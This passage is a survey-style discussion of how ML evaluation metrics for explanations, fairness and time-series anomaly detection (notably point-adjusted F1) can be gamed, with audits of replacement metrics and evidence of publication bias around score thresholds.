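A method can also exploit what a metric measures. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, did this to metrics for explanations of text classifiers. An explanation here is a set of highlighted words that supposedly led the classifier to its prediction. The ERASER benchmark tests whether they really did by deleting words and watching the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it predicted:

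comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words

sufficiency = confidence on the highlighted words alone − confidence on the full text

Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that a film review is positive, and 40% confident once the highlighted words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. But a program can learn to recognise a text with words missing, because it looks different from an ordinary review. Hsia and colleagues put such a detector in front of the classifier. If the text was whole, the classifier worked as usual. If the text consisted only of highlighted words, the program reported 100% confidence, and if those words were missing, it reported 0%. In the example, this would raise comprehensiveness to 0.7.

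The predictions and explanations for whole reviews did not change, and the classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4%. These scores are for the film reviews, with words chosen by three established methods and at random. The sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency cannot exceed 1.

| Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness, before | Comprehensiveness, after | Sum of both scores, before | Sum of both scores, after |
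|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

With the detector, random words had a higher total than any established method did without it. Most of the gain was in comprehensiveness, because the classifier was already about 86% confident on the highlighted words alone, which left little room to raise sufficiency. The average total rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on the film reviews and from 0.05 to 0.88 on a set of yes-or-no questions. On two of the other three datasets, the detector sometimes mistook a whole text for a partial one, and the classifier's F1 fell by up to 1.5 points.

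Another set of metrics, EVAL-X, uses a separate model to catch explanations that merely encode the predicted class. Hsia and colleagues evaded detection by highlighting the words most typical of whichever class the classifier had predicted. With ten words highlighted, the separate model was 83.7% accurate, compared with 92.5% for the classifier. This drop was too small to count as detection, which they defined as a drop of more than 10%.

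These experiments show that the metrics can be exploited, not that any published method exploited them. Anyone who read the code would notice the detector at once. A method trained directly to score well might learn a similar trick that is harder to spot, but that is a conjecture.

### Making a classifier look fair

Fairness metrics offer even more choice, because people disagree about what fairness is. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, trained a classifier to predict patients' use of medical services from a US survey and compared Black and white people on 12 metrics. Four pointed to bias against white people and eight to bias against Black people, so a developer could support either claim by choosing a single metric to report. These counts reflect only the direction of each difference, not its size, and some differences may have been due to chance.

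One can also keep the same metric and search through characteristics such as age, sex or marital status for the result one wants. Meding and Hagendorff found a 12.1-point difference in recall by race, which was statistically significant alone but not after they corrected for the 134 characteristics they could have tested. Someone could leave out the correction to show bias, or report a characteristic with no difference to show fairness.

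Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, kept the metric and the protected characteristic fixed and changed only how they applied the metric. They trained 61,440 versions of a model that uses US census data to predict who has public health insurance. For each version, they measured the gaps between racial groups in recall and in false alarm rate, and used the larger gap as the score, where 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is completely unfair. They calculated this score in 28 ways, varying whether to merge all minorities into one group, whether to drop some groups, and which people to include.

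Each model was evaluated in 28 ways. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 values were at least 0.9 apart, and for 5.80% they ran from 0 to 1. One model with a typical spread had a value of 0.638 on the full test data with all groups kept separate, but a perfect 0 under another evaluation. Small groups probably explain much of this spread, because the metric takes the largest gap between any two groups. A group of only a few people can push the value close to 1, and merging or dropping that group lowers it. Some of the 28 choices, such as testing only in San Francisco, would be hard to defend, but a reader who sees only the final number can't tell which choice produced it.

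### When does optimising become manipulation?

Hsia and colleagues write that working on a metric within the rules "should not be regarded as mere 'gaming'", because a benchmark exists to inspire such work. Their example is ImageNet, where lowering the error rate took real advances in computer vision. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) discusses the objection that benchmarks encourage gaming and cites Goodhart's law, but also writes that climbing leaderboards "has been the main way machine learning advances".

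This reply is convincing if a higher score also brings people closer to what they wanted from the metric. One test is whether the gain also appears under another reasonable measure of the same goal. The detector in front of the text classifier fails this test because it doesn't change the highlighted words, so any measure of those words alone would show no gain. The vote of random lists fails it when scored on fresh labels. The skewed classifier's lead disappears under both averaged F1 and accuracy.

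Threshold tuning is a harder case. Moving a threshold never changes ROC AUC, but a well-chosen threshold helps anyone who needs yes-or-no decisions, so tuning it on validation data is a normal part of building a classifier. If authors claim that their method separates the classes better than a baseline, its lead should survive when they tune both thresholds the same way, and should also show up in ROC AUC or a similar measure.

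The second measure has to serve the same goal as the first, or the test will wrongly count honest work as manipulation. A classifier that scores higher than its rivals on F1 but lower on F2 may be right for people who worry more about false alarms. The same difficulty arises in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Because the groups' reoffending rates differed, COMPAS could not meet both standards. Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of manipulation, because each used a defensible metric for a different idea of fairness.

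The two measures must also be able to rank classifiers differently. The Jaccard index, TP / (TP + FP + FN), always puts classifiers in the same order as F1, so it isn't an independent check. A method that gained on F1 by exploiting a flaw in the scoring would gain on the Jaccard index too. The same problem arises with any two metrics calculated from predictions that faulty preprocessing has already changed, as point adjustment does in anomaly detection.

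## What happened when anomaly detection adopted a score that random guesses could win?

In time-series anomaly detection, a detector monitors a stream of measurements, such as a website's orders per minute, and classifies each moment as normal or anomalous. Point adjustment is a correction that researchers apply to its predictions before calculating F1. The inventors of point adjustment had a good practical reason for it, but it allowed random guesses to outscore published methods, and researchers still disagree about what should replace it.

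### One alarm per incident

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the adjustment along with a detector called Donut, which was tested on minute-by-minute business data from a large internet company. If a fault lasts an hour, the staff handling it need one alarm, not sixty, but plain F1 counts every unflagged minute as a miss. Xu and colleagues therefore treated a whole anomalous segment as detected if the detector flagged any moment in it, and left everything outside the segments unchanged. Other metrics already served this purpose, but most had not caught on, probably because they were too complicated.

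Their illustration has two anomalous segments of three moments each. The detector flags two moments in one segment and none in the other, and it wrongly flags two normal moments. Adjustment raises precision from 0.50 to 0.60 and recall from 0.33 to 0.50, which looks harmless.

The effect is much larger with longer segments. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 moments are anomalous, in ten segments of 100, and a detector flags 2% of all moments at random. These are its average results.

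| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 20 | 867 |
| False negatives | 980 | 133 |
| False positives | 180 | 180 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.02 | 0.87 |
| F1 | 0.03 | 0.85 |

The chance of missing all 100 moments of a segment is 0.98^100, or 13%, so the detector hits 87% of the segments. When a few random flags land in a segment, all 100 of its moments count as true positives, while a false alarm counts only once.

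A far better detector can score lower than this one. Suppose the better detector finds seven of the ten segments, flags half the moments in each, and raises 50 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.50 before adjustment and 0.80 after.

In general, if a share b of moments is anomalous, segments are L moments long and the detector flags a share q at random, then after adjustment

recall = 1 − (1 − q)^L

precision = b · recall / (b · recall + (1 − b) · q)

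A random detector can also choose q to suit the data. With b still at 10%, this is the best it can do.

| Segment length | Best share to flag | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 12% | 0.52 |
| 100 | 2.7% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.97 |

Xu and colleagues wrote that an alarm anywhere in the segment was acceptable "if the delay is not too long", and they reported the average delay next to F1. But the adjusted F1 does not depend on delay, so an alarm in the last minute of an hour-long fault counts as much as one in the first.

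### Random scores against published methods

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) derived this effect mathematically and tested it on five benchmarks. SWaT and WADI contain data from water systems, MSL and SMAP from spacecraft, and SMD from servers. The researchers gave every moment a random score and compared the adjusted F1 with that of seven published methods. The random scores beat all seven on every benchmark except SMD. Without the adjustment, the random scores generally had the lowest F1.

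The published methods had therefore learned something, but adjusted F1 was a poor way to measure it. If random scores can rank first, a method's lead may come only from scattering its alarms more widely. Kim and colleagues also found that a method's adjusted F1 was only weakly related to its plain F1, so the adjustment could change the ranking as well as raise the scores. Even a group that tuned its model honestly for adjusted F1 would tend to keep changes that scattered more alarms.

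Kim and colleagues found that an untrained model performed about as well as existing methods even on plain F1, without the adjustment. They concluded that the field needed better baselines as well as a better metric.

Published values also vary considerably because some papers apply the adjustment and others don't, as Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series*. In the example above, a reader who compared the good detector's plain F1 of 0.50 with the random detector's adjusted 0.85 would wrongly conclude that the random detector was better.

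### The replacement metrics

Much of the inflation in the score comes from precision. The random detector flagged only 20 anomalous moments, but point adjustment counts 867 against its 180 false alarms when calculating precision. One remedy is to calculate recall over segments and precision over moments, which gives the random detector a recall of 0.87, a precision of 0.10 and an F1 of 0.18. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, recommend a composite score of this kind when one warning per anomaly is enough. They also describe a version of point adjustment that credits a segment only if an alarm comes within its first k moments. With k = 5, the random detector's F1 falls from 0.85 to about 0.15.

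Kim and colleagues proposed PA%K, which adjusts a segment only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K = 20, a detector that flags 2% of moments at random will almost never trigger the adjustment in a segment of 100 moments, because it would have to flag 20 of them. To trigger it regularly, the detector would have to flag about a fifth of all moments, including some 1,800 normal ones.

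In *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022) showed how to fool older metrics that count each unbroken run of flagged moments as one prediction. Their program flagged every other moment within one easily spotted anomaly, which produced many correct predictions, then flagged everything outside that anomaly, which produced at most two wrong ones. On SWaT, it reached an F1 of 0.99 under one of these metrics, compared with 0.46 for the best real detector.

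Their replacement, affiliation F1, measures how close the alarms are to the anomalies. It divides the series into zones by assigning every moment to the nearest anomaly. A flagged moment scores 1 if it is inside the anomaly. Otherwise, it scores the probability that a random moment in the same zone would be at least as far away. Precision is the average of these scores, and recall makes the same comparison in the other direction, from each anomalous moment to the nearest alarm.

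A detector that flags everything has an affiliation recall of 1 and a precision of 1/2 + p²/2, where p is the anomaly's share of its zone. For rare anomalies, its F1 is about 0.67. Huet and colleagues explain that a precision near 0.5 means the detector's output gives no information about where the anomaly is, but this is no longer visible once precision and recall are combined. In their results on New York taxi data, the program that flagged nearly everything had an affiliation F1 of 0.70, while three real detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.67.

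VUS (volume under the surface) deals with labels whose boundaries are uncertain. It adds a buffer on both sides of each anomaly and gives partial credit for alarms within it. It then calculates the area under a curve for every buffer length from zero to some maximum and averages the results. VUS-ROC uses the ROC curve and VUS-PR the precision-recall curve, so neither needs a threshold. Boniol, Franklin and Paparrizos (2025) report in *VUS* that their measures are significantly more robust than others in tests with noise and misaligned labels.

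However, the maximum buffer is a setting of the metric, and changing it can change which detector ranks first. Sylligardos, Huang and colleagues (2026) evaluated 32 detectors on 870 series in *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection*. A random score had an average VUS-PR of 0.03 with no buffer and 0.16 with a maximum buffer of 128 time steps. As the maximum rose from 2 to 128, one version of a detector called MOMENT climbed from 13th place to first, because long buffers give higher scores to detectors that respond broadly around an anomaly. The group, which includes two of VUS's developers, proposes a correction that picks a buffer for each anomaly and subtracts the score expected by chance. With this correction, the random score averaged 0.04.

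### Forty-one random attempts

Most of the evidence that the replacement scores worked came from the people who had proposed them. Zongye Lyu, who had proposed none, tried to game them in *Did We Actually Fix It?*. The main test used the 250 time series in the UCR Anomaly Archive, each with one anomaly that typically covers 0.34% of the time points.

For every series, Lyu generated 41 sets of scores that had no information about the anomaly: ten of pure noise, ten random walks (which drift smoothly up and down), ten with a single spike in a random place, ten with regular spikes and one constant. Lyu compared these with six real detectors. A set succeeded if its result on the metric reached 90% of the best real detector's result on that series, and a metric counted as gameable if this happened on at least a quarter of the series.

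| | Success with one attempt | Success with the best of 10 | Success with the best of 41 | Typical score of one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% | 0.68 |
| VUS-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.60 |
| ROC AUC | 4% | 25% | 60% | 0.50 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% | 0.02 |
| VUS-PR | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.009 |
| PR AUC | 2% | 5% | 8% | 0.006 |

With one attempt, no replacement metric was gameable, so in this sense the replacements solved the problem that Kim and colleagues had found. Reporting the best of several attempts brought the problem back for some of them. Affiliation F1 became gameable with the best of three attempts and VUS-ROC with the best of 11. With the best of all 41, random attempts succeeded on about 76% of the series under point-adjusted F1, and more often under affiliation F1.

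VUS-ROC and VUS-PR come from the same developers and use the same buffers. Yet on 131 series, the best of 41 attempts succeeded under VUS-ROC and failed under VUS-PR, while the reverse never happened.

### Why luck helps with one curve and not the other

A random walk changes so slowly that its score is nearly constant across a short anomaly. Its ROC AUC is then the share of normal moments with lower scores, which is roughly equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In Lyu's tests, the best real detector typically had a ROC AUC of 0.99, and a random walk needed 0.89 to succeed. Its chance of reaching that score is about 11% on one attempt and 68% over ten.

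The best real detector's PR AUC was typically only 0.51, so a random walk needed 0.46. Even 0.46 is hard to reach by chance, because when 0.34% of moments are anomalous, precision gets that high only if the anomaly scores higher than 99.6% of the normal moments. The chance of this is 0.4% on one attempt and 4% over ten. This calculation is rough, since it uses typical values and ignores the buffers, but it reproduces the gap between the two curves.

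Affiliation F1 is easy to win for another reason, as it gives alarms credit for being near the anomaly. The best real detector typically scored 1.00, so an attempt needed 0.90 to win, and random scores already start at about 0.68. A single random alarm has a one-in-ten chance of landing in the tenth of the series closest to the anomaly, which is enough for a precision of 0.9 and about the same recall. When Lyu moved correct detections away from the anomaly by four times the typical anomaly's length, they still reached at least 98% of the best real score on a typical series.

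### How far the audit goes

Lyu used only six real detectors, all fairly simple, and did not compare random scores with the results on published leaderboards. Stronger detectors would hardly change the findings for affiliation F1 and the ROC metrics, because the best real detector typically already scored between 0.97 and 1.00 on the series where random attempts succeeded. On the PR metrics, stronger detectors might make random attempts succeed even less often, because those attempts succeeded mainly on series where every real detector did badly.

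The rates also depend on the benchmark. Lyu repeated the test on SMD, SMAP, MSL and NAB, which have between 22 and 52 series each. No metric could be gamed with a single attempt. With the best of 41 attempts, affiliation F1 was inflated on only 7% of the series in SMD and VUS-ROC on none, because the real detectors did very well there. On NAB, even VUS-PR was inflated on 25% of the series, so every metric could be gamed on at least one benchmark.

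A more serious limit is that Lyu picked the best attempt separately for each series. A group that ran each seed on the whole archive and reported the best average would gain much less, because good and bad luck would mostly cancel out across series. If the ROC AUC on each series is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average over 250 series has a standard deviation of only 0.018. The best of 41 such averages would be about 0.54, far below a real detector's score. The 98% and 60% therefore apply when people select results series by series or report only a few series. They would greatly overstate the effect of choosing one lucky seed for a whole benchmark.

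### What the PR metrics still miss

Lyu recommends PR-based metrics, VUS-PR above all, whereas McDermott and colleagues warned against choosing PR AUC just because positives are rare. These positions are compatible because a metric can be hard to win by luck and still be wrong for some tasks. PR AUC gives the most weight to the highest-scored cases, and random scores seldom put an anomaly among them, so guessing rarely earns a high score. McDermott and colleagues preferred ROC AUC for tasks such as cancer screening because of this same weighting.

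PR metrics also fail to reward what Xu and colleagues originally wanted. *DQE* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares a detector that covers one anomaly well and misses the rest with one that briefly flags every anomaly. Someone who wants one alarm per incident would prefer the second detector.

| | Covers one anomaly well | Briefly flags every anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| PR AUC | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| VUS-PR | 0.14 | 0.13 |
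| Affiliation F1 | 0.33 | 0.98 |

Affiliation F1 gets this comparison right by a wide margin, although it is the easiest of the replacement metrics to win by random guessing. Li and colleagues chose the example to support their own metric, but it shows a real conflict between preventing lucky wins and rewarding useful alarms. They agree with Lyu that affiliation F1, VUS-ROC and ROC AUC give random detections high scores.

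In *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics*, Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) checked 37 existing metrics against nine properties they thought a metric should have, such as preferring earlier alarms and fewer false ones. None had all nine, and they proposed two new metrics that do. Not everyone would accept the whole list. For example, it penalises repeated alarms within one anomaly, but these would matter little to a user whose software merges them. The check also left out VUS and other metrics that use the anomaly scores directly.

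### What papers report now

Researchers kept using point adjustment for years after it was criticised. *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024) describes Kim and colleagues' result but says that most methods still used the adjustment. It reports adjusted F1 alongside plain F1 and PA%K. *Detecting the Undetectable* (July 2026) still lists adjusted F1 among three "widely adopted" metrics. It acknowledges that the adjustment can overestimate performance, and also reports plain F1 and the area under the PA%K curve as K goes from 0 to 100.

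Other recent work gives the adjustment a smaller role. *No Scale Left Behind* (September 2026) follows TSB-AD, a large benchmark that recommends VUS-PR as its main metric and includes adjusted F1 for completeness. In *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), Zhong, Yu and colleagues advise against adjusted F1 and say the field has no accepted standard. They favour VUS and variants of the affiliation metric, including some that members of the group had proposed. Sylligardos and colleagues call VUS a de facto choice.

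These papers are too few to show how common each metric is, but they show that adjusted F1 still appeared beside its replacements more than four years after Kim and colleagues first posted their paper. One likely reason is that authors reuse old results. The 2024 paper on data augmentation took scores for competing methods from earlier publications where possible, and many of those scores were available only in adjusted form.

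## Do classifiers that would win on another metric go unpublished?

Authors who reuse old scores can compare a new method only with published ones, which could hide another effect of Goodhart's law. If authors and reviewers judge classifiers by one metric, a classifier that would have won on another may never be published. In the earlier example with 100 positives among 1,000 cases, A had the best F1 and C the best F2. If the benchmark ranks by F1 and only A is published, a reader who needs high recall never learns about C, which finds 95 of the positives, while A finds 60.

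Nobody has a list of unpublished classifiers, so the evidence is indirect. The answer is yes only if the metric influences what gets published and some of the unpublished classifiers beat the published ones on another reasonable metric. There is a fair amount of evidence for the first condition and very little for the second.

### How a cut-off creates a trade-off

Selection by F1 should leave a trace among the classifiers that survive it. Suppose researchers build many classifiers whose precision and recall are unrelated, with each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. They publish only those with an F1 of at least c. A classifier with precision P then needs

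recall ≥ c · P / (2P − c)

Here are the results for c = 0.64, a cut-off that A and B meet and C doesn't.

| Precision | Lowest recall that gets published | Average recall among published classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

A classifier with low precision gets published only if its recall is very high, so among published classifiers recall tends to fall as precision rises. About 21% of the classifiers are published, and the correlation between their precision and recall is −0.32, compared with zero before selection. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

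The trade-off between precision and recall is much tighter if nobody can yet build a classifier far above the state of the art. Among classifiers with an F1 between 0.64 and 0.70, the correlation between the two is −0.92. A reader who saw only these classifiers might conclude that high precision and high recall naturally conflict, even though the cut-off and the limit on F1 produced the whole pattern.

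Classifier C is not in the published group, and higher recall alone could not have put it there. Its precision is 0.388, so even perfect recall would give it an F1 of only 0.56. No classifier with a precision below 0.47 can reach the F1 needed for publication, whatever its recall.

All of this is derived from simple assumptions, not from evidence about real classifiers. A trade-off between precision and recall among published classifiers wouldn't show that they had been selected by F1, because lowering a model's threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision anyway.

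### Sixty methods on fifty-three videos

Piérard and colleagues examined a large set of published results that might show such a trace. The results come from a public website on background subtraction and cover about 60 methods that classified the pixels of 53 videos. The site ranks the methods by a combination of criteria, and this ranking correlates well with F1.

Piérard and colleagues expected competitors to avoid extreme thresholds, which they took to mean that a method's false alarm rate would be below the prevalence and its recall above it. Of the published results, 99.4% met both conditions. At a prevalence of 10%, only 9% of all possible combinations of false alarm rate and recall meet them. A and B would, with false alarm rates of 2.2% and 7.8%, but C would not, because its false alarm rate is 16.7%. Classifiers like C are therefore almost absent from the site.

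Publication selection could explain their absence, but so could the choice of threshold. A team that knows how the site ranks methods will probably set its threshold to suit that ranking before it submits. The model then appears on the leaderboard, but without its high-recall setting. This is closer to what Piérard and colleagues had in mind, since they wrote about the thresholds competitors choose, not about unpublished methods.

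The task itself may also explain much of the clustering. When foreground is rare, a method whose false alarm rate equals the prevalence produces nearly as many false alarms as there are foreground pixels, so its precision can't be much above one half, even with perfect recall. Many users would reject such a method even if they weren't judging it by F1.

On average, precision and recall put 62% of the pairs of methods in the same order, a Kendall correlation of +0.24. On individual videos the correlation ran from −0.31 to 0.65. If the results were spread evenly over the expected region and positives were rare, the two metrics would agree on about 75% of pairs. Precision and recall therefore disagree somewhat more often among the published methods than they would under an even spread, but far less often than in the narrow band above, where the trade-off is nearly perfect. Differences in threshold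 could explain the extra disagreement.

This is weak evidence against strong selection by F1, because two things could hide such selection. Leaderboard entries accumulate over years as methods improve, so newer methods may beat older ones on both precision and recall even if each year's entries trade one for the other. Each method is also tested on many videos, and selection by overall score need not produce a trade-off on any single video.

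The choice of metric affects how published methods rank. The β at which the F-beta ranking is halfway between precision and recall ranged from 0.29 on one video to 22.79 on another, and was between 0.5 and 2 on only 35 of the 53 videos. Where precision and recall ranked a pair of methods in opposite orders, F1 matched the halfway ranking 78% of the time on average, but only 52% of the time on the worst video. An author deciding whether a method was good enough to submit could therefore decide differently under a different β. The data can't show how many authors faced that decision and chose not to submit.

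### ROC AUC values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9

Medical researchers often use round values of ROC AUC as thresholds for labelling performance. One published scale calls values from 0.7 to 0.8 acceptable, from 0.8 to 0.9 excellent, and above 0.9 outstanding. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) pointed out that these thresholds have no scientific basis and suspected that researchers were treating them as targets.

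To find out, they used a program to extract ROC AUC values from abstracts in PubMed, a database of health and medical research. It found 306,888 values in 96,986 abstracts. The main analysis left out 92,529 values that were limits of confidence intervals. It also left out 2,106 values that authors had reported to one decimal place, because rounding alone would create peaks at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

Nobody knows how the values would be distributed without pressure to score well, but the distribution should be smooth, because there is no medical reason for 0.81 to be much more common than 0.79. White and colleagues therefore counted the values in bins 0.01 wide and fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, to the counts. They gave the spline only four degrees of freedom, so it could follow the broad rise and fall of the counts but not a jump from one bin to the next. The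 difference between each count and the curve shows where there are too many or too few values.

White and colleagues found clear surpluses of AUC values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and shortfalls below them, amounting to thousands of unexpected results. The jumps remained when they kept only the highest value from each abstract. Their program made some mistakes, particularly by counting mentions of the limits themselves, such as "an AUC above 0.8 is excellent". These mistakes would add to the counts at exactly 0.70 and 0.80, which belong to the bins below the limits, so correcting them would make the jumps larger.

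White and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to "hacking", meaning that researchers reanalyse their data or choose among models until a value passes the threshold. Leaving low results unpublished would produce the same pattern. Suppose that, without hacking, 900 results would fall in each of the two bins on either side of 0.80. If researchers rework 100 of the lower results until they pass, the counts become 800 and 1,000. The counts would be the same if each bin had started with 1,000 results and researchers had left 200 of the lower ones unpublished. The smooth curve passes near 900 in both cases, so the shortfall below 0.80 and the surplus above it are also the same.

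To separate the influence of authors from that of journals, White and colleagues looked at *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and does not select papers for novelty or impact. The values in its papers showed a similar pattern, with many more just above 0.8 than just below. This suggests that authors produce much of the pattern before submission. White and colleagues still think peer reviewers and editors probably favour higher values.

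The *PLOS ONE* result doesn't rule out the influence of other journals either. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) repeats an argument from earlier work that authors who hold back negative results may be responding to editors' preferences. An author who has learned from other journals that 0.79 is disappointing will probably still think so when writing for *PLOS ONE*. Some of the papers may also have gone to a more selective journal first.

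These histograms are good evidence that a metric's value influences what appears in abstracts. They cover only one metric, so they can't show whether the missing models were better in some other way. At least some probably were, because a model with a ROC AUC of 0.79 is barely worse than one with 0.81 and could easily have a higher recall at the threshold a doctor would use.

### Small studies with high accuracy

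Selection by score should also inflate the published results of small studies more than those of large ones, because chance affects small studies more. Suppose many teams build classifiers with a true accuracy of 75% and publish only if they measure at least 75%. The average published accuracy would be about 79.6% for teams that test on 40 cases, but only 76.1% for those that test on 1,000.

In published studies that classify brain disorders, accuracy falls as samples grow, although more training data should improve it. Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, explain this with a model in which the effects of luck and overfitting (learning the quirks of a particular dataset) shrink as the sample grows, and a team publishes only if its accuracy exceeds a cut-off. They used truncated regression, which allows for missing results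 below a cut-off, to estimate the accuracy that classifiers would approach with unlimited data. For three disorders, they compared this estimate with the result of a large individual study. All the classifiers compared used brain scans to separate patients from healthy people.

| Disorder | Estimated limit (95% interval) | Accuracy in a large study | Sample size of that study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.88 (0.84–0.96) | 0.91 | 85,721 |
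| Schizophrenia | 0.73 (0.70–0.81) | 0.80 | 1,100 |
| Autism | 0.87 (0.80–0.93) | 0.75 | 1,026 |

Two of the three large studies fall within the fairly wide intervals, and the autism study falls well below. The model recovered the true curve in simulations where the researchers knew it, so the method can work when its assumptions hold. But overfitting and unpublished results both inflate the reported results of small studies, and a good fit can't show how much each contributed. Like the PubMed histograms, this analysis concerns selection by a single metric.

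### What reviewers reward

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, makes rejected submissions public along with their reviews. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) analysed 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025. Of these, 10,416 had ratings close to the point where the chance of acceptance is one half, and ICLR rejected 5,494 of them. Researchers could recover confusion matrices from the rejected classification papers where possible and check whether any of their classifiers would have won on another metric.

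Large studies of ICLR reviews have looked mainly at influences on acceptance other than benchmark scores. Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025), in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?*, studied over 28,000 submissions and found that prompt, substantial replies to reviewers were associated with a much higher chance of acceptance, often despite initial scepticism. Clearer writing and earlier submission also correlated with acceptance. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025), a paper's overall rating correlated most strongly with its rating for "contribution", followed by "soundness". Benchmark scores are therefore not the only filter, but they may still matter a great deal, since a reviewer can easily judge a paper's contribution by whether it beats the state of the art.

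Authors evidently believe that rank is worth advertising. *Position* (Oh, 2026), which argues for more careful claims about rank, examined papers accepted at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share whose abstracts mention "state-of-the-art" often exceeded 30%. This doesn't show that the phrase helps a paper get accepted, because the count didn't include rejected papers, and an abstract can mention the state of the art without claiming to beat it.

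There is more direct evidence from natural-language processing. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the field's main conferences, warns reviewers against a list of lazy reasons for criticising a paper. Two of these are that the results are negative and that they don't surpass the state of the art. The guidelines call state-of-the-art results "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", since a method may instead be more efficient, fairer or easier to interpret. These warnings suggest that reviewers do raise such objections.

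Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, confirmed that reviewers make both objections. Experts labelled 500 passages from the weaknesses sections of 2022 reviews, and the most common problem they found was unjustified requests for extra experiments. The counts don't measure how often reviewers in general complain about low scores, because a language model first selected passages that looked lazy. The paper also cites a report on the 2023 ACL conference, where lazy reasons of all kinds made up 24.3% of the problems that authors reported with their reviews.

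The pressure seems to vary between fields. *The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) reports interviews with eight computer science researchers about leaderboards for language models. All three who worked on natural-language processing said reviewers expect comparisons with state-of-the-art models. Those in human-computer interaction and in systems and privacy research reported no such pressure. Eight people, mostly students at one university, can't represent whole fields, and a demand to compare with the best model is weaker than a demand to beat it. One of the three described looking for areas that leaderboards cover poorly instead of competing on crowded benchmarks, so the pressure may sometimes redirect work rather than suppress it.

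Some official advice works against selection by score. *Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023), on research into search and other ways of finding information, lists justifying a method solely by its score, without a prior reason to think it worth trying, among the common problems that can lead to rejection. A reviewer who followed this advice would be harder on a top-scoring method with no explanation, but not necessarily easier on a well-explained method that scored lower.

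### Work that never reaches a reviewer

Authors can also drop a classifier before review. In *Position*, an argument for publishing negative results, Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) write that researchers may quickly abandon a method that doesn't beat the state of the art, because they expect reviewers to reject it. They add that people who must publish regularly will avoid projects likely to fail, so some ideas never become classifiers. They don't measure either effect, and they mention that reviewers have rejected some of their own papers for uncompetitive results.

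They define a negative result as a new method failing to perform significantly better than existing methods on relevant problems, so whether a result is negative depends on the performance metric. If A is the existing method and C is the new one, C has a negative result under F1 and, if the difference is statistically significant, a positive one under F2, even though its predictions are the same.

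Negative results are rare in print. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* reports a survey in which none of 43 papers introducing new methods reached a negative conclusion. The paper illustrates how this could happen with a hypothetical example in which ten teams try the same promising idea, which doesn't work. Eight get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets a good result by luck and the tenth tunes the method until it looks good, so readers see only the two successes.

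*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a similar review of 82 articles that applied machine learning to the equations of fluid flow. In 93% of them the authors claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. The reviewers, McGreivy and Hakim, concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. However, weak baselines could also partly explain the lack of negative results, because a method that would lose to a strong baseline can beat a weak one and be published as a success.

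The best comparison comes from psychology, where some journals accept registered reports, papers whose publication is guaranteed before the results are known. The same paper cites a study that found positive results in 96% of 152 standard papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. The gap suggests that much of the usual success rate comes from selection and flexible analysis, though part of the gap may arise because researchers choose registered reports for riskier hypotheses. It is unclear how far these figures apply to machine learning, where researchers can keep changing a method until it wins.

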